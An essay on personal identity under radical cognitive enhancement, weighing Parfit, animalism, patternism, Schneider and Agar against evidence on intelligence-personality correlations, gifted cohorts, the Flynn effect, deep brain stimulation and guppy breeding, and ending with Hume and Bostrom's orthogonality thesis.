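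An invented example shows how far connectedness and continuity can come apart. Suppose the teacher starts with 1,000 direct links from one day to the next, and reaches the far level by a long series of upgrades. Each upgrade preserves 95 per cent of the links that are left, and every link runs the same risk each time, whatever happened before. Of the original 1,000, about 950 survive the first upgrade and about 902 the second. After *n* upgrades the surviving share is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

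- after 13 upgrades, about 51 per cent
- after 14 upgrades, about 49 per cent
- after 45 upgrades, just under 10 per cent

Meanwhile she keeps forming new memories and plans, so each stage still has about 95 per cent of what the stage before it had. Because every neighbouring pair is strongly connected, she is the same person by continuity after 14 upgrades, 45 or a thousand. Connectedness depends only on what the first and last stages share. By that measure, the woman after 14 upgrades is no longer strongly connected to the teacher, and after 45 the teacher is mostly gone. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because continuity doesn't require the first and last stages to be strongly connected.

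The result depends heavily on assuming that the losses are independent. If the upgrades always removed only the newest links, a core of the teacher's original links could last indefinitely. If each upgrade instead removed a different 50 of the original 1,000, none would be left after 20 upgrades. The count also gives her memory of a bus timetable the same weight as her love for her sister. The figures therefore can't be used to predict the effects of a real enhancement, but they do show that the total loss can be large even if a doctor keeps a promise to make every step small.

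This kind of loss also happens without enhancement, as the general lost most of the boy simply by getting old. The bioethicist Walter Glannon argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and plans could not hold a person together for so long. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him several centuries, and that old people often remember their early adulthood well. He adds that better memory would remove much of the difficulty. Some upgrades would therefore preserve more of the teacher than ordinary forgetting leaves. With a mnemonist's memory, she might be more strongly connected at 80 to her younger self than any of her friends are to theirs.

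If psychological continuity is the right theory, then the teacher can in principle remain the same person under all three methods. The danger is sudden change, because an operation that replaced most of her memories and traits overnight would break that continuity, whether the method was genetic or electronic.

### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit drew his most surprising conclusion from the condition about branching. Suppose the technicians run the teacher's scan on two computers. Both resulting women are continuous with her. They can't both be her, since there are two of them, and neither has a better claim than the other. So the teacher has not survived, although she would have if the second computer had not worked.

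Eric Olson, a philosopher who rejects the psychological theory, raises a further objection to the rule in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. He points out that Martians might be scanning his brain at this moment and creating a person psychologically continuous with him. If branching ends a life, he could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence and a new man would finish it, even though nothing in his body or thoughts had changed.

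Parfit kept the rule but denied that identity matters. It would be absurd for the teacher to welcome one upload and dread two, because a second computer can't turn a good outcome into one as bad as death. She is as closely related to each of the two women as she would have been to one alone. So the psychological relation must be what she had reason to care about, and it is unimportant whether we call the result "her".

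Weir imagines an intermediate case, a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half of a patient's brain with silicon circuits. Parfit denied that the person who wakes up must be either her or somebody else, although this seems obvious before the operation. If a person's survival just consists in physical and psychological continuities, then asking whether the patient survived may be like asking whether England was still the same nation after the Norman Conquest of 1066. Someone who knew every fact about the Conquest would only have to decide whether to call England the same nation.

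Parfit thought psychological connectedness mattered more than psychological continuity. The teacher should therefore ask how much of her psychology will remain after 45 upgrades, rather than whether the resulting woman will be her. She could reasonably care about the woman after three upgrades almost as much as she cares about herself a year from now, and much less about the woman after 45.

People who want to be enhanced therefore can't easily rely on Parfit for support. Weir describes a dilemma for transhumanists, who hope that technology will take people far beyond present human limits. They want posthuman lives for *themselves*, and he argues that this makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact, something like the presence of an indivisible soul. But they think they could survive as machines because they take a person to be no more than a set of continuities. If that is so, their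 special concern for their own futures is misplaced. Weir considers the main attempts to escape Parfit's conclusion and judges that they either fail or don't help transhumanists.

The dilemma seems less severe for the teacher than for someone who hopes to live forever in a computer. Her gene therapy produces only one woman, so there is no branching. If that woman remembers the teacher's life and carries on with her plans, the teacher has much of what she wanted from survival, even on Parfit's view. People don't need to believe in a soul to pay into a pension for their old age, when they will have changed greatly. But if Parfit is right, the teacher can't take comfort in assuming that "it will still be me" outweighs any amount of change.

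### The living animal

Many people would say this discussion starts in the wrong place, because the teacher is a living body and has been one since before she had any memories. This view is called animalism, and Olson is its best-known defender. He writes in *To be human is to be animal* that each of us is a biological organism, a member of a primate species.

That sounds like common sense, but Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, calls the view deeply unpopular among philosophers. His main argument begins with the human animal sitting in the teacher's chair. It has a working human brain, so it presumably thinks. If the teacher is something other than that animal, then two beings are thinking her thoughts, and she can't know which of them she is. It is much simpler to suppose that she is the animal.

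For an animalist, the teacher survives gene therapy. The same organism stays alive while its brain improves, so the same individual reaches the far level, whatever happens to her memories. She doesn't survive uploading, because an organism can't be transferred as data. The artificial neurons are harder to judge. An animal can survive with an artificial hip, and perhaps with a partly artificial brain, but at some stage an animalist has to ask whether a living organism remains or only the machine that was once inside it.

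The usual objection to animalism concerns transplants. If surgeons moved the teacher's cerebrum, the part of the brain she thinks with, into another woman's empty skull, most people would expect the teacher to wake up in the new body. Animalism implies that she stays behind, alive and mindless, while a stranger wakes up with her memories. An animalist can answer that we are confusing the teacher with what we value about her. That may be right, but the theory then offers little comfort. The teacher would also survive as the same animal in a permanent coma, so her husband could know that she had survived her enhancement without knowing whether he would ever talk with her again.

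### The pattern in the stream

The inventor Ray Kurzweil points out that the body constantly replaces its material, and says that even neurons change all their molecules within a month. He compares himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream" as it rushes past the rocks, which can last for years even though the water is always new. On this view, the teacher is a pattern of information that currently runs on a brain but could run on something else.

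The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this view patternism. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she tests it on Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain condition, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. After the scan, he finds that he is still in his old body and still has the condition, while the android has his pattern. If having that pattern were enough to be Jake, both the man and the android would be Jake.

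Kurzweil could add that the pattern must also follow a continuous path through space, as a living body does. Schneider thinks this gives the right answer about Jake, but it also rules out uploading, which was the theory's main attraction. Olson raises a related problem about copies. One group of admirers wants to use an old brain scan to bring Wittgenstein back to life. Another wants only a replica, to spare the philosopher himself an exhausting interrogation, but would have to do exactly the same thing as the first group.

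In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), Turner and Schneider object more generally that a program is an abstract thing, like an equation, and exists at no particular place or time, so it cannot be the teacher, who is in a classroom on a Tuesday and moves chalk. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, likewise argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case there could be as many of one person as there are copies of a book. A patternist can reply that the teacher is the *running* of a program, which does happen at a time and place. But two computers can run one program at once, so the puzzle of the two uploads remains. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that these puzzles are no harder than the older ones about moving a person into another body. That is fair, though the older puzzles have no agreed solution either.

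Apart from the problem of copies, the pattern view fits intelligence enhancement badly. Taken strictly, it implies that a perfect replica is the teacher, because it has her pattern, but that the woman who merely had gene therapy is not, because becoming much cleverer changed her pattern. This seems backwards. To avoid it, a patternist has to say that the pattern may change as long as it changes gradually. The view then becomes a version of psychological continuity and has the same weakness, which is that the final pattern may have almost nothing in common with the first.

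### Replacing the brain, and Schneider's warning

Schneider asks readers to imagine a shop called the Center for Mind Design. One of its products, Human Calculator, gives the customer exceptional mathematical ability. Another, called Merge, gradually improves all her mental functions and moves them to remote computers over five years. Schneider argues that even if Merge is medically safe, a sensible customer needs to know which of her properties are essential, meaning that she would cease to exist without them. If she is essentially a brain, then at some point too little of her brain will be left for her to survive. In an interview with Horgan, *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider calls this "brain drain".

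Supporters of gradual replacement have a good answer to this. Suppose surgeons replace one of the teacher's neurons with an artificial one that does exactly the same job. That can't kill her, because people lose single neurons without noticing. Replacing a second one can't kill her either. If no single replacement kills her, she must still be alive after the last. She goes on talking and marking homework throughout, and her husband never sees her die.

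A defender of the brain view can answer that the teacher could disappear gradually, since many tiny steps may cross a blurred boundary, as they do with the implant that improves her memory by one per cent a month. This reply is consistent but hard to believe. If she is conscious and feels no interruption, it is difficult to say what has gradually been lost apart from the cells themselves.

But the argument relies on each artificial neuron doing exactly what the old one did, so the teacher ends up with an artificial brain and is no cleverer than before. The surgeons were supposed to be installing *better* neurons, which would change her thoughts as well as the material that produces them. So even if the argument works, it shows only that she could survive a change of material, not that she could survive becoming far more intelligent.

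Schneider separates the question of survival from that of consciousness. If microchips can't support experience, the Merge customer might become an unconscious machine that behaves just as she did. Schneider thinks we could test for this by putting chips into the relevant parts of patients' brains and asking them whether any of their experience has disappeared. Critics can object that if a chip perfectly copied the work of the old tissue, patients would give the same answers even if they had lost some experience. Even Schneider can suggest no test for identity, since a duplicate with all the original person's memories would sincerely claim to be her.

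Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" because they see no way to settle the matter. They want people to be suspicious of any promise that a person will survive drastic brain change, and they want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about personal identity, much as a genetic counsellor explains the implications of a test. They also think chips should, where possible, supplement healthy brain tissue rather than replace it. Schneider told Horgan that she would keep to slow, biological enhancements herself.

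This cautious advice isn't neutral between the theories. Slow biological change is the safe choice if the teacher is an animal or a brain. If she is a set of memories and traits, a gene therapy that transformed them could end her as surely as a chip could, and Turner and Schneider concede that even supplements might be too radical for a person to survive. Their disclosure rule is also hard to apply in practice, because a drug company can report how many patients had seizures, but nobody knows how to estimate the probability that Parfit was right.

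If he was right, the choice is also less like a gamble with death than Schneider suggests. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if we didn't survive it. How much caution is worth also depends on the alternative. Schneider said that if a brain tumour were going to kill her within a month, she might take the chips and hope. The teacher is healthy and in her forties, so she has much more to lose by being wrong.

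### Agar's argument from memory

Nicholas Agar worries about what a much cleverer mind would do with its memories. He claims only that radical enhancement could destroy identity, and that taking the risk would be imprudent. The academic John Danaher sets out the reasoning in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

The teacher's brain stores an outline of her wedding, and each time she remembers the day she fills in the outline from what she now knows, believes and cares about. Late in his Alzheimer's disease, Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot that he had been president. Agar suspects that many of the outlines were still there, but that Reagan had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in. Radical enhancement would alter this background too, by changing what seems important. Danaher was proud of having just cycled 120 kilometres, but an enhanced Danaher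 would hardly think the ride worth remembering. The far-level woman could look up any day of the teacher's life, but might never want to. Agar thinks such memories are integral to a person's identity, so her identity is at risk if she loses interest in them.

Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*. She comes from a society at about the level of sixteenth-century Europe, and gains great strength and the ability to sense radio waves and switch off pain. Afterwards she cares less and less about who she used to be. Danaher notes that her people were backward and patriarchal, which could explain her loss of interest even without the enhancements. Agar thinks she would have drifted away anyway.

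Agar's argument moves doubtfully from not caring about memories to not remembering. Danaher's version of the premise is that the enhanced person may no longer be "able (or, rather, willing)" to rebuild her memories, but being unwilling is very different from being unable. If the far-level woman could recall the wedding but never bothered to, her husband would have a serious complaint, but his wife would still exist. People also keep fond memories of games that would now bore them within a minute. The bike ride is a favourable example for Agar because it impressed Danaher by being difficult. A wedding's importance never depended on difficulty, so greater ability would not make it seem trivial. Agar's argument is strongest for the teacher's achievements and weakest for her attachments, unless those attachments fade, which is a question about her values.

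Danaher says that Agar's argument is meant to work for "identity" in the sense of both survival as the same individual and whatever makes continued existence worth having. The argument suits the second sense much better. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, describes the loss as one that makes a future existence less valuable to us. The teacher could accept that, and refuse radical enhancement because of it, while being certain that she would survive. The two senses are easy to confuse. *Enhancement and Identity*, a review from social psychology, reports that they are distinct in philosophy but that psychological findings blur the boundary.

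### Adding without taking away

Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who might envy the life of the composer Joseph Haydn. To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality, so it is hard to see how he would be there to enjoy that life. A person who became posthuman, however, could keep their memories and projects, along with much of their personality, and gain new capacities.

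Bostrom lists conditions that would most strengthen the case that an augmented person is still the same individual. The change adds capacities without sacrificing any. It happens gradually, and she freely chooses each step. She can still use her old abilities occasionally, and she keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships. The change also makes sense as part of her life story. Bostrom doesn't think every condition has to hold, since nobody applies such a strict standard to emigration or religious conversion.

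A teacher who met all these conditions would have a strong claim to be the same individual on most of the theories above. But Agar doubts whether anyone could meet them at the far level, because what she can newly understand may change how much she cares about what she already had. She might still be able to play her old card game but never do so. Agar is not reassured if the change is gradual. He replies to Danaher that we try to prevent dementia even though it is usually gradual too.

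Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, tries to avoid the problem by spreading the steps over generations. Each generation would accept only a moderate enhancement relative to its own starting point, and some of the changes would come before birth or in infancy, when there is hardly any settled identity to disturb. After enough generations, people would be radically enhanced by our standards, though none of them would have gone through a radical change. Nobody would undergo more than one or two of the upgrades that each keep 95 per cent. This may well protect everyone involved, but it gives the teacher no way to reach the far level, which nobody would reach until long after the teacher's death.

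### Growing up

The most familiar case of a large rise in intelligence is childhood. Every adult was once a baby who could not talk, and Bostrom uses this fact to test theories of identity. If a theory implies that an adult is the same individual as that baby, it should also imply that she would remain the same individual after further changes that are no more profound. If it implies that she is a different individual, then growing up already breaks identity in the theory's sense, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for a child.

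This is a very strong argument about numerical identity. The teacher is the individual in her mother's photographs, so an enormous gain in intelligence can't by itself end an individual's existence. But the argument doesn't establish that another such gain would be good for her, or that she would lose as little from it as she did from the first.

Agar's main objection is about the role of childhood in a life. Danaher (2014), in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, explains that Agar defines adulthood as the stage at which a being has the resources to make final plans for its life, and childhood as preparation for that stage. This is why parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army. If a posthuman stage lay ahead, the teacher's marriage and career would also become provisional, like a child's plan to be a pirate. Once posthuman, she might look forward to a further stage,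 then another, and so remain a child for ever. Danaher objects that Agar assumes his conclusion by defining adulthood as the last stage and then criticising anyone who wants to go further. Agar answers that the definition rests on rational capacities, which ordinary adults already have.

Agar also notes that most children want to grow up. They love their toys but are excited about doing what their parents do. Their parents have already grown up and can steer them away from choices they would regret. No posthuman can do that for the teacher. Danaher replies that the first volunteers could guide the rest. They could, but they would have no guide themselves, and the others would need some reason to trust their reports.

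The comparison fails most clearly because an adult has more to lose than a toddler. Brennan notes that people on average remember nothing from before their third birthday. Nobody mourns this, because a toddler has no marriage or unfinished work, and only the beginnings of an idea of who she is. Judged by direct connections alone, the teacher and the two-year-old she once was are nearly strangers, but neither is worse off for it. If the teacher forgot her thirties as completely as she has forgotten her early childhood, people would treat it as a serious medical problem.

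## Evidence on how intelligence and character are connected

Agar's prediction that a much cleverer woman would lose interest in her old life is partly a claim about psychology. Nobody has tested it directly, because nobody knows how to make an adult much cleverer. But psychologists have been giving people both ability tests and personality questionnaires for about a century, so there is good evidence on how strongly intelligence and personality are correlated in people today.

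### Ability and personality

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a set of broad traits that questionnaires measure: openness (curiosity and an interest in ideas and art), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled several hundred samples for each trait and calculated its correlation with general mental ability. A correlation of 1 would mean that ability and the trait always rise together in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

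| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | Chance that the cleverer of two people scores higher on it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .26 | 58% |
| Conscientiousness | .01 | 50% |
| Agreeableness | −.01 | 50% |
| Extraversion | −.02 | 49% |
| Neuroticism | −.08 | 47% |

The last column follows from the correlations if both scores have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For a correlation of *r*, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

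So if the teacher is cleverer than a colleague, and we know nothing else about them, our best guess is that she is also more open, but we would be wrong about 42 times in 100. For agreeableness, the guess would be no better than chance. A wider gap in ability makes the guess about openness more reliable. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. If the teacher scores 30 points above her colleague, the chance that she is the more open one rises to about 65 per cent.

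Psychologists would call .26 a fairly large effect. *Of Anchors & Sails*, the book that reports these results, uses a guideline of .10 for a small effect, .20 for medium and .30 for large. Another analysis, *Personality and intelligence* (2022), covers 162,636 people and gives similar figures, .20 for openness and −.09 for neuroticism. However, in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, Colom and Shih Ma (2024) tested 299 Spanish university students and found that the cleverer ones tended to be less agreeable, with a correlation of −.24. That sample was small and 83 per cent female, so it can't outweigh an estimate close to zero from nearly 330,000 people.

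More intelligent people tend to be more open, mainly in the sense that they enjoy thinking more. In Stanek and Ones' tables, interest in ideas correlates .40 with general mental ability, while interest in beauty and art correlates only .06.

Compassion is the trait we would most like to know about, but the evidence on it is the least stable. The main table puts its correlation with general mental ability at .26, as high as that of openness. But more than 99 per cent of the people in that estimate came from Project Talent, a survey that tested American high-school students in 1960. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), the correlation falls to −.01, based on 16 smaller samples with about 3,000 people in total. The correlation for industriousness also falls, from .32 to .13. Project Talent was large and representative, so there is no good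 reason to ignore it, but a single survey with a single questionnaire is weak evidence that clever people are kinder, and the other samples don't suggest that they are less kind.

Low correlations also partly reflect how psychologists built the questionnaires. According to *Non-Cognitive Predictors*, the designers of the Big Five test deliberately avoided any overlap with intelligence tests. The questionnaires also cover only part of character. They measure how warm the teacher is towards people in general, but not her particular attachments, such as her love for her sister, which are what her husband would be afraid of losing.

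It is also unclear what causes what. Test anxiety correlates −.20 with general mental ability, which could mean that less able people have more reason to dread tests, or that dreading tests lowers people's scores. Even if ability influences personality as people grow up, raising an adult's ability might not have the same effect.

### The top of the human range

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, has followed several groups of very able people into middle age. In the early 1980s its researchers gave 12-year-olds the SAT, an exam for university applicants, and identified 334 whose mathematical or verbal scores put them in the top one in 10,000 for their age. If ability follows a bell curve, that cutoff corresponds to an IQ of about 156.

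By the age of 50, about half the men in this group and 60 per cent of the women had doctorates, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of Americans. Their ways of life varied much more. Very able people differ in their interests as widely as everyone else does. In two older and slightly less selective groups, most people had married someone about as well educated as themselves. At 50, the men and women in these groups differed in how they divided their time and in how much they cared about work, family, community and religion, much as men and women do in the general population.

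They also seem to be reasonably happy. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently, 40-Year Study Shows*, the psychologist David Lubinski says that the older participants, both men and women, were pleased with the quality of their lives. That tells us little without a comparison with people of ordinary ability, and unhappy people may be less inclined to answer a long survey. About 69 per cent of the one-in-10,000 group answered at 50. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) that did compare gifted young people with others, and found that their life satisfaction differed by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Most of the pooled studies were small.

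There is little sign that the modest correlations between intelligence and personality in the general population stop holding at very high intelligence. We might expect them to if very high intelligence produced a different kind of character. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* estimates that gifted adolescents score about half a standard deviation higher than others on openness and about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on neuroticism. The gap in openness is roughly what the ordinary correlation would predict for people with IQs above 130.

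Character also matters among people who are all extremely able. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow followed up 714 science and engineering graduate students from leading American universities 25 years later. Those who had become leaders in their fields showed small to medium differences from the others in interests, values and personality, as measured near the start of their training.

The teacher could remain herself at the polymath's level, since people near that level have almost every sort of character. But those people grew up with their abilities and chose their spouses and careers with the minds they still have. None of them outgrew both because of a sudden increase in intelligence at 45.

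### Rising scores

Average intelligence test scores have also risen across whole populations, by about two to four points a decade since the early twentieth century, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who first described it systematically. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* puts the American rise at three points a decade for about a century.

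Thirty points is two standard deviations. The average American today would have an IQ of about 130 by the standards of a century ago, and the average American of the 1920s would have an IQ of about 70 by today's, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Many psychologists doubt that the gains are in intelligence as such, because it is hard to believe that the people who built skyscrapers and wrote *The Great Gatsby* were, on average, close to intellectually disabled.

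Their doubt depends on the idea of general intelligence, or *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use *g* to describe this common factor. If *g* itself had risen, we might expect scores to improve on all the tests, especially those that depend on it most. But gains have been about twice as large for solving unfamiliar problems as for using acquired knowledge. Some researchers therefore call the effect "hollow", as *To g or Not to g?* explains, while others reply that better living conditions let people specialise, so uneven gains are to be expected. Austria is an odd case because scores there rose between 2005 and 2018 while the common factor weakened, meaning that the different tests became less closely related to one another.

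The rise in IQ scores has also stopped or reversed in several places. Danish scores peaked in the early 1990s and then fell, according to *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise*, and researchers have since reported declines in Norway and the United States. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found a decline in German students' reasoning with figures.

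Schooling raises a similar problem, because it may improve test scores without raising general intelligence (*g*). Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Many of these studies used changes in the school-leaving age or school-entry dates, which makes it less likely that the gain appeared only because clever children stayed at school longer. But an earlier paper by Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined about 1,100 Scots who were tested at 11 and again at around 70, and its results best fitted a model in which schooling improved particular skills directly, without raising *g*. A year of algebra can therefore make someone better at number puzzles without making them better at understanding other people.

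If the rise in IQ scores known as the Flynn effect doesn't reflect higher intelligence, it is almost no evidence of how greater intelligence would change a person. If it does, a population's average intelligence can rise by two standard deviations while its members stay recognisably human, since we can easily understand our great-grandparents' love letters. Their values did differ from ours, often badly, but so did their incomes, schools and laws, and nobody can say how much of the change came from higher intelligence. The rise also took generations, so it doesn't show how an equally large increase within one adult's life would affect that person or their marriage.

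### When people say "not the same person"

Another line of research examines which changes in a person make others say that she is no longer the same. *The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments with imaginary cases. In one, people judged how far someone would still be the same person after taking a pill that permanently changed a single part of her mind. Changes to moral traits, such as honesty or kindness, made the most difference. Memories mattered a fair amount, especially emotional ones and those about the person's own life. Perception and basic mental abilities mattered about as little as physical traits.

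In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages social and moral conduct; Alzheimer's disease, which usually begins with memory loss; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in identity, and relatives of those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis reported the least. When the researchers separated the effects of the symptoms statistically, moral change best explained whether a patient still seemed to be the same person, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

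This doesn't count against Locke's memory test, because he was asking about numerical identity and the relatives were probably describing qualitative change. The study measures recognition of character best, and its results suggest that the teacher's husband could accept a very large change in her memory if she stayed kind and honest.

Whether people think someone is still the same person depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. He survived, but his friends reportedly said that he was "no longer Gage". Tobia (*Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect*, 2015) told some readers about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and others about a cruel Phineas who became kind. The two changes were equally large, but readers were more inclined to say that he was no longer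 the same man when he had become cruel. One likely reason is that many people think of a person's true self as good, so they see improvement as revealing that self.

This should help the enhanced teacher, provided her husband sees the change in her as an improvement. More patience with his mother would probably count as one. If she began to make moral judgments he couldn't follow, he might see the same change as a decline, whatever its merits.

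People also seem reluctant to enhance traits they consider central to themselves. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young people which of a set of imaginary drugs they would take. They were much more willing to improve traits such as memory, which they considered less fundamental to who they were, than traits such as ease in company. But when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling the real self instead of enhancing it, this preference disappeared.

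All these results suggest that intellectual ability is fairly peripheral to a person, but none of the studies covered a large increase in it. Losing basic mental ability, or taking a drug to improve memory, leaves most of what someone notices and cares about unchanged, but an increase to the far level might change much of it.

### Electrodes in the brain

Deep brain stimulation is one of the few treatments designed to change how an adult's brain works from one day to the next. A surgeon implants electrodes that deliver steady electrical pulses, most often to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off, so they can sometimes see a change in personality appear and disappear.

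Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) describe a Dutch man in his late fifties who had deep brain stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music, but some months after the operation he developed a passion for Johnny Cash and played almost nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. His friends would still have recognised him easily, but the case shows that a small current can change a taste that seems to be part of who a person is.

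Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) reported more serious problems after interviewing 29 Parkinson's patients in Paris before and after surgery. The patients moved much more easily after their operations, but 19 of them said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Some also had trouble in their marriages or lost interest in their work.

Philosophers and ethicists often cite such cases, but they disagree about how typical they are. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018), argue that a large ethical literature relies on a small number of first-hand studies, and that the evidence falls far short of showing that personality change is frequent. Pugh and colleagues (2018) replied that the claim was exaggerated but not baseless, since some patients do change and the usual questionnaires can miss it. Such changes are also hard to attribute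 to the stimulation alone, because Parkinson's itself affects mood, doctors usually reduce a patient's drugs after the operation, and someone who has organised a marriage around an illness may find it disorienting to get well.

Stimulation doesn't raise intelligence, and many Parkinson's patients who receive it become slightly slower at finding words, so even the most worrying figures aren't direct evidence about intelligence. They do suggest that an intervention can change character as a side effect while leaving intellect much as it was. If an implant made the teacher both brilliant and cold, we couldn't assume that the brilliance caused the coldness, because the position of the electrodes might have caused it instead.

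### Guppies with larger brains

No one can ethically breed people for intelligence, but biologists at Stockholm University have bred guppies for brain size. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* explains that they let each pair breed before dissecting it, because weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish. They then kept the offspring of the parents whose brains were largest or smallest for their body length. They repeated this in three separate sets of lines, which makes it less likely that any difference arose by chance. After five generations, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, the large-brained fish had brains 15.4 per cent larger relative to body size and 11.9 per cent more neurons than the small-brained fish.

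The large-brained fish are probably cleverer. The females did better in a learning task, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defended that interpretation against the biologists Healy and Rowe. *A larger brain confers a benefit* reports that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to the females more quickly. But in a test that repeatedly reversed the rule the fish had learned, brain size made no difference to their strategies.

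In the first generations, the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young, presumably because brain tissue uses a lot of energy.

Guppies bred for larger brains also changed in temperament, although nobody had selected for that. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, found that large-brained guppies explored an unfamiliar tank more and released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined. The large-brained females were also bolder, but not reckless. When van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, showed the fish a model predator, large-brained females spent less time on the risky act of swimming up to inspect it. Brain size made no difference in males.

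One explanation the researchers considered is that a larger brain lets a fish assess a threat more quickly. If so, these females may be just as afraid of predators as small-brained ones and only need a shorter look. Like the ant who leaves the poisoned bait alone because she cares about her colony, they would be behaving quite differently, possibly from the same motive as before.

The guppy experiments don't establish that intelligence makes fish bold. The same genes might enlarge the brain and lower the stress response by separate routes. The experiments also mostly compare large-brained fish with small-brained ones, so the difference could come from the small-brained lines having become more timid. And as with the Flynn effect, no individual's brain or temperament changed during its life.

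### Beyond the measured range

An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, so the size of the population limits how high scores can go. If scores followed the bell curve all the way up, the most intelligent of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. The far-level teacher wouldn't have an IQ of 300 or 1,000, because no existing population is large enough for her to hold that rank.

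Suppose someone had an IQ of 400, which is 20 standard deviations above average. The correlation of .26 between intelligence and openness would predict an openness score 5.2 standard deviations above average, higher than that of all but about one person in ten million. The correlation of −.01 between intelligence and agreeableness would predict almost no change in agreeableness. We would have no reason to believe that prediction, because both correlations come from people who differ modestly in ability and have much the same kind of brain. A relationship that is nearly flat over that range could become steep outside it.

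The animal evidence also covers a small range. The two lines of guppies differ by only 12 per cent in their number of neurons, whereas a human has 340,000 times as many neurons as an ant.

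## Whether values survive a large increase in intelligence

The teacher is loyal to her sister. She rings her every Sunday, lent her money when her shop failed, and usually takes her side in a quarrel before hearing the details. We can't infer from correlations between ability and personality in people today whether this loyalty would last at the far level. We need to know how a person's aims depend on her understanding, and philosophers have given opposite answers to that question.

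### Hume and the rationalists

David Hume thought that people use reason to work out how to get what they want, but that reasoning alone cannot make them want something new for its own sake. If the teacher wants her sister's happiness for its own sake, then on Hume's view greater intelligence makes her better at helping her sister and gives her no reason to stop.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends a modern relative of this view, the orthogonality thesis. He claims that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent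 mind with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not remain intelligent for long.

Rationalists think that aims can be mistaken and that better understanding corrects them. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has made no mistake about the facts, but Parfit thinks his preference is irrational. If he is right, a person who understood reasons better might lose some of her present aims, plausibly including loyalty to a sister. In 1793 William Godwin argued that we have no reason to favour people because they are our relatives. If a fire left time to rescue only one person, he thought we should save a great writer before his chambermaid, even if the chambermaid was our own mother.

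Other rationalists think we have excellent reasons to favour our families. Rationalism therefore implies that the teacher would keep whatever values she already has right as her intelligence rose, not that she would lose her character. Nobody can say how much she would keep without first settling which values are right.

Bostrom replies that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. The man who ignores Tuesdays could be superb at planning even if he lacks some of a fully rational person's sensitivity to reasons. This defends the thesis well for machines but less well for the teacher, because she already has whatever capacity humans have for recognising reasons, and enhancement might well improve that capacity along with her planning.

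The orthogonality thesis also concerns which minds are possible. Both a far-level woman devoted to her sister and one who never thinks of her are possible, so the teacher can't use the thesis to predict which she would become. Bostrom says that an uploaded mind might inherit the original person's motives and keep some of them after further enhancement, but that its values could easily become corrupted along the way.

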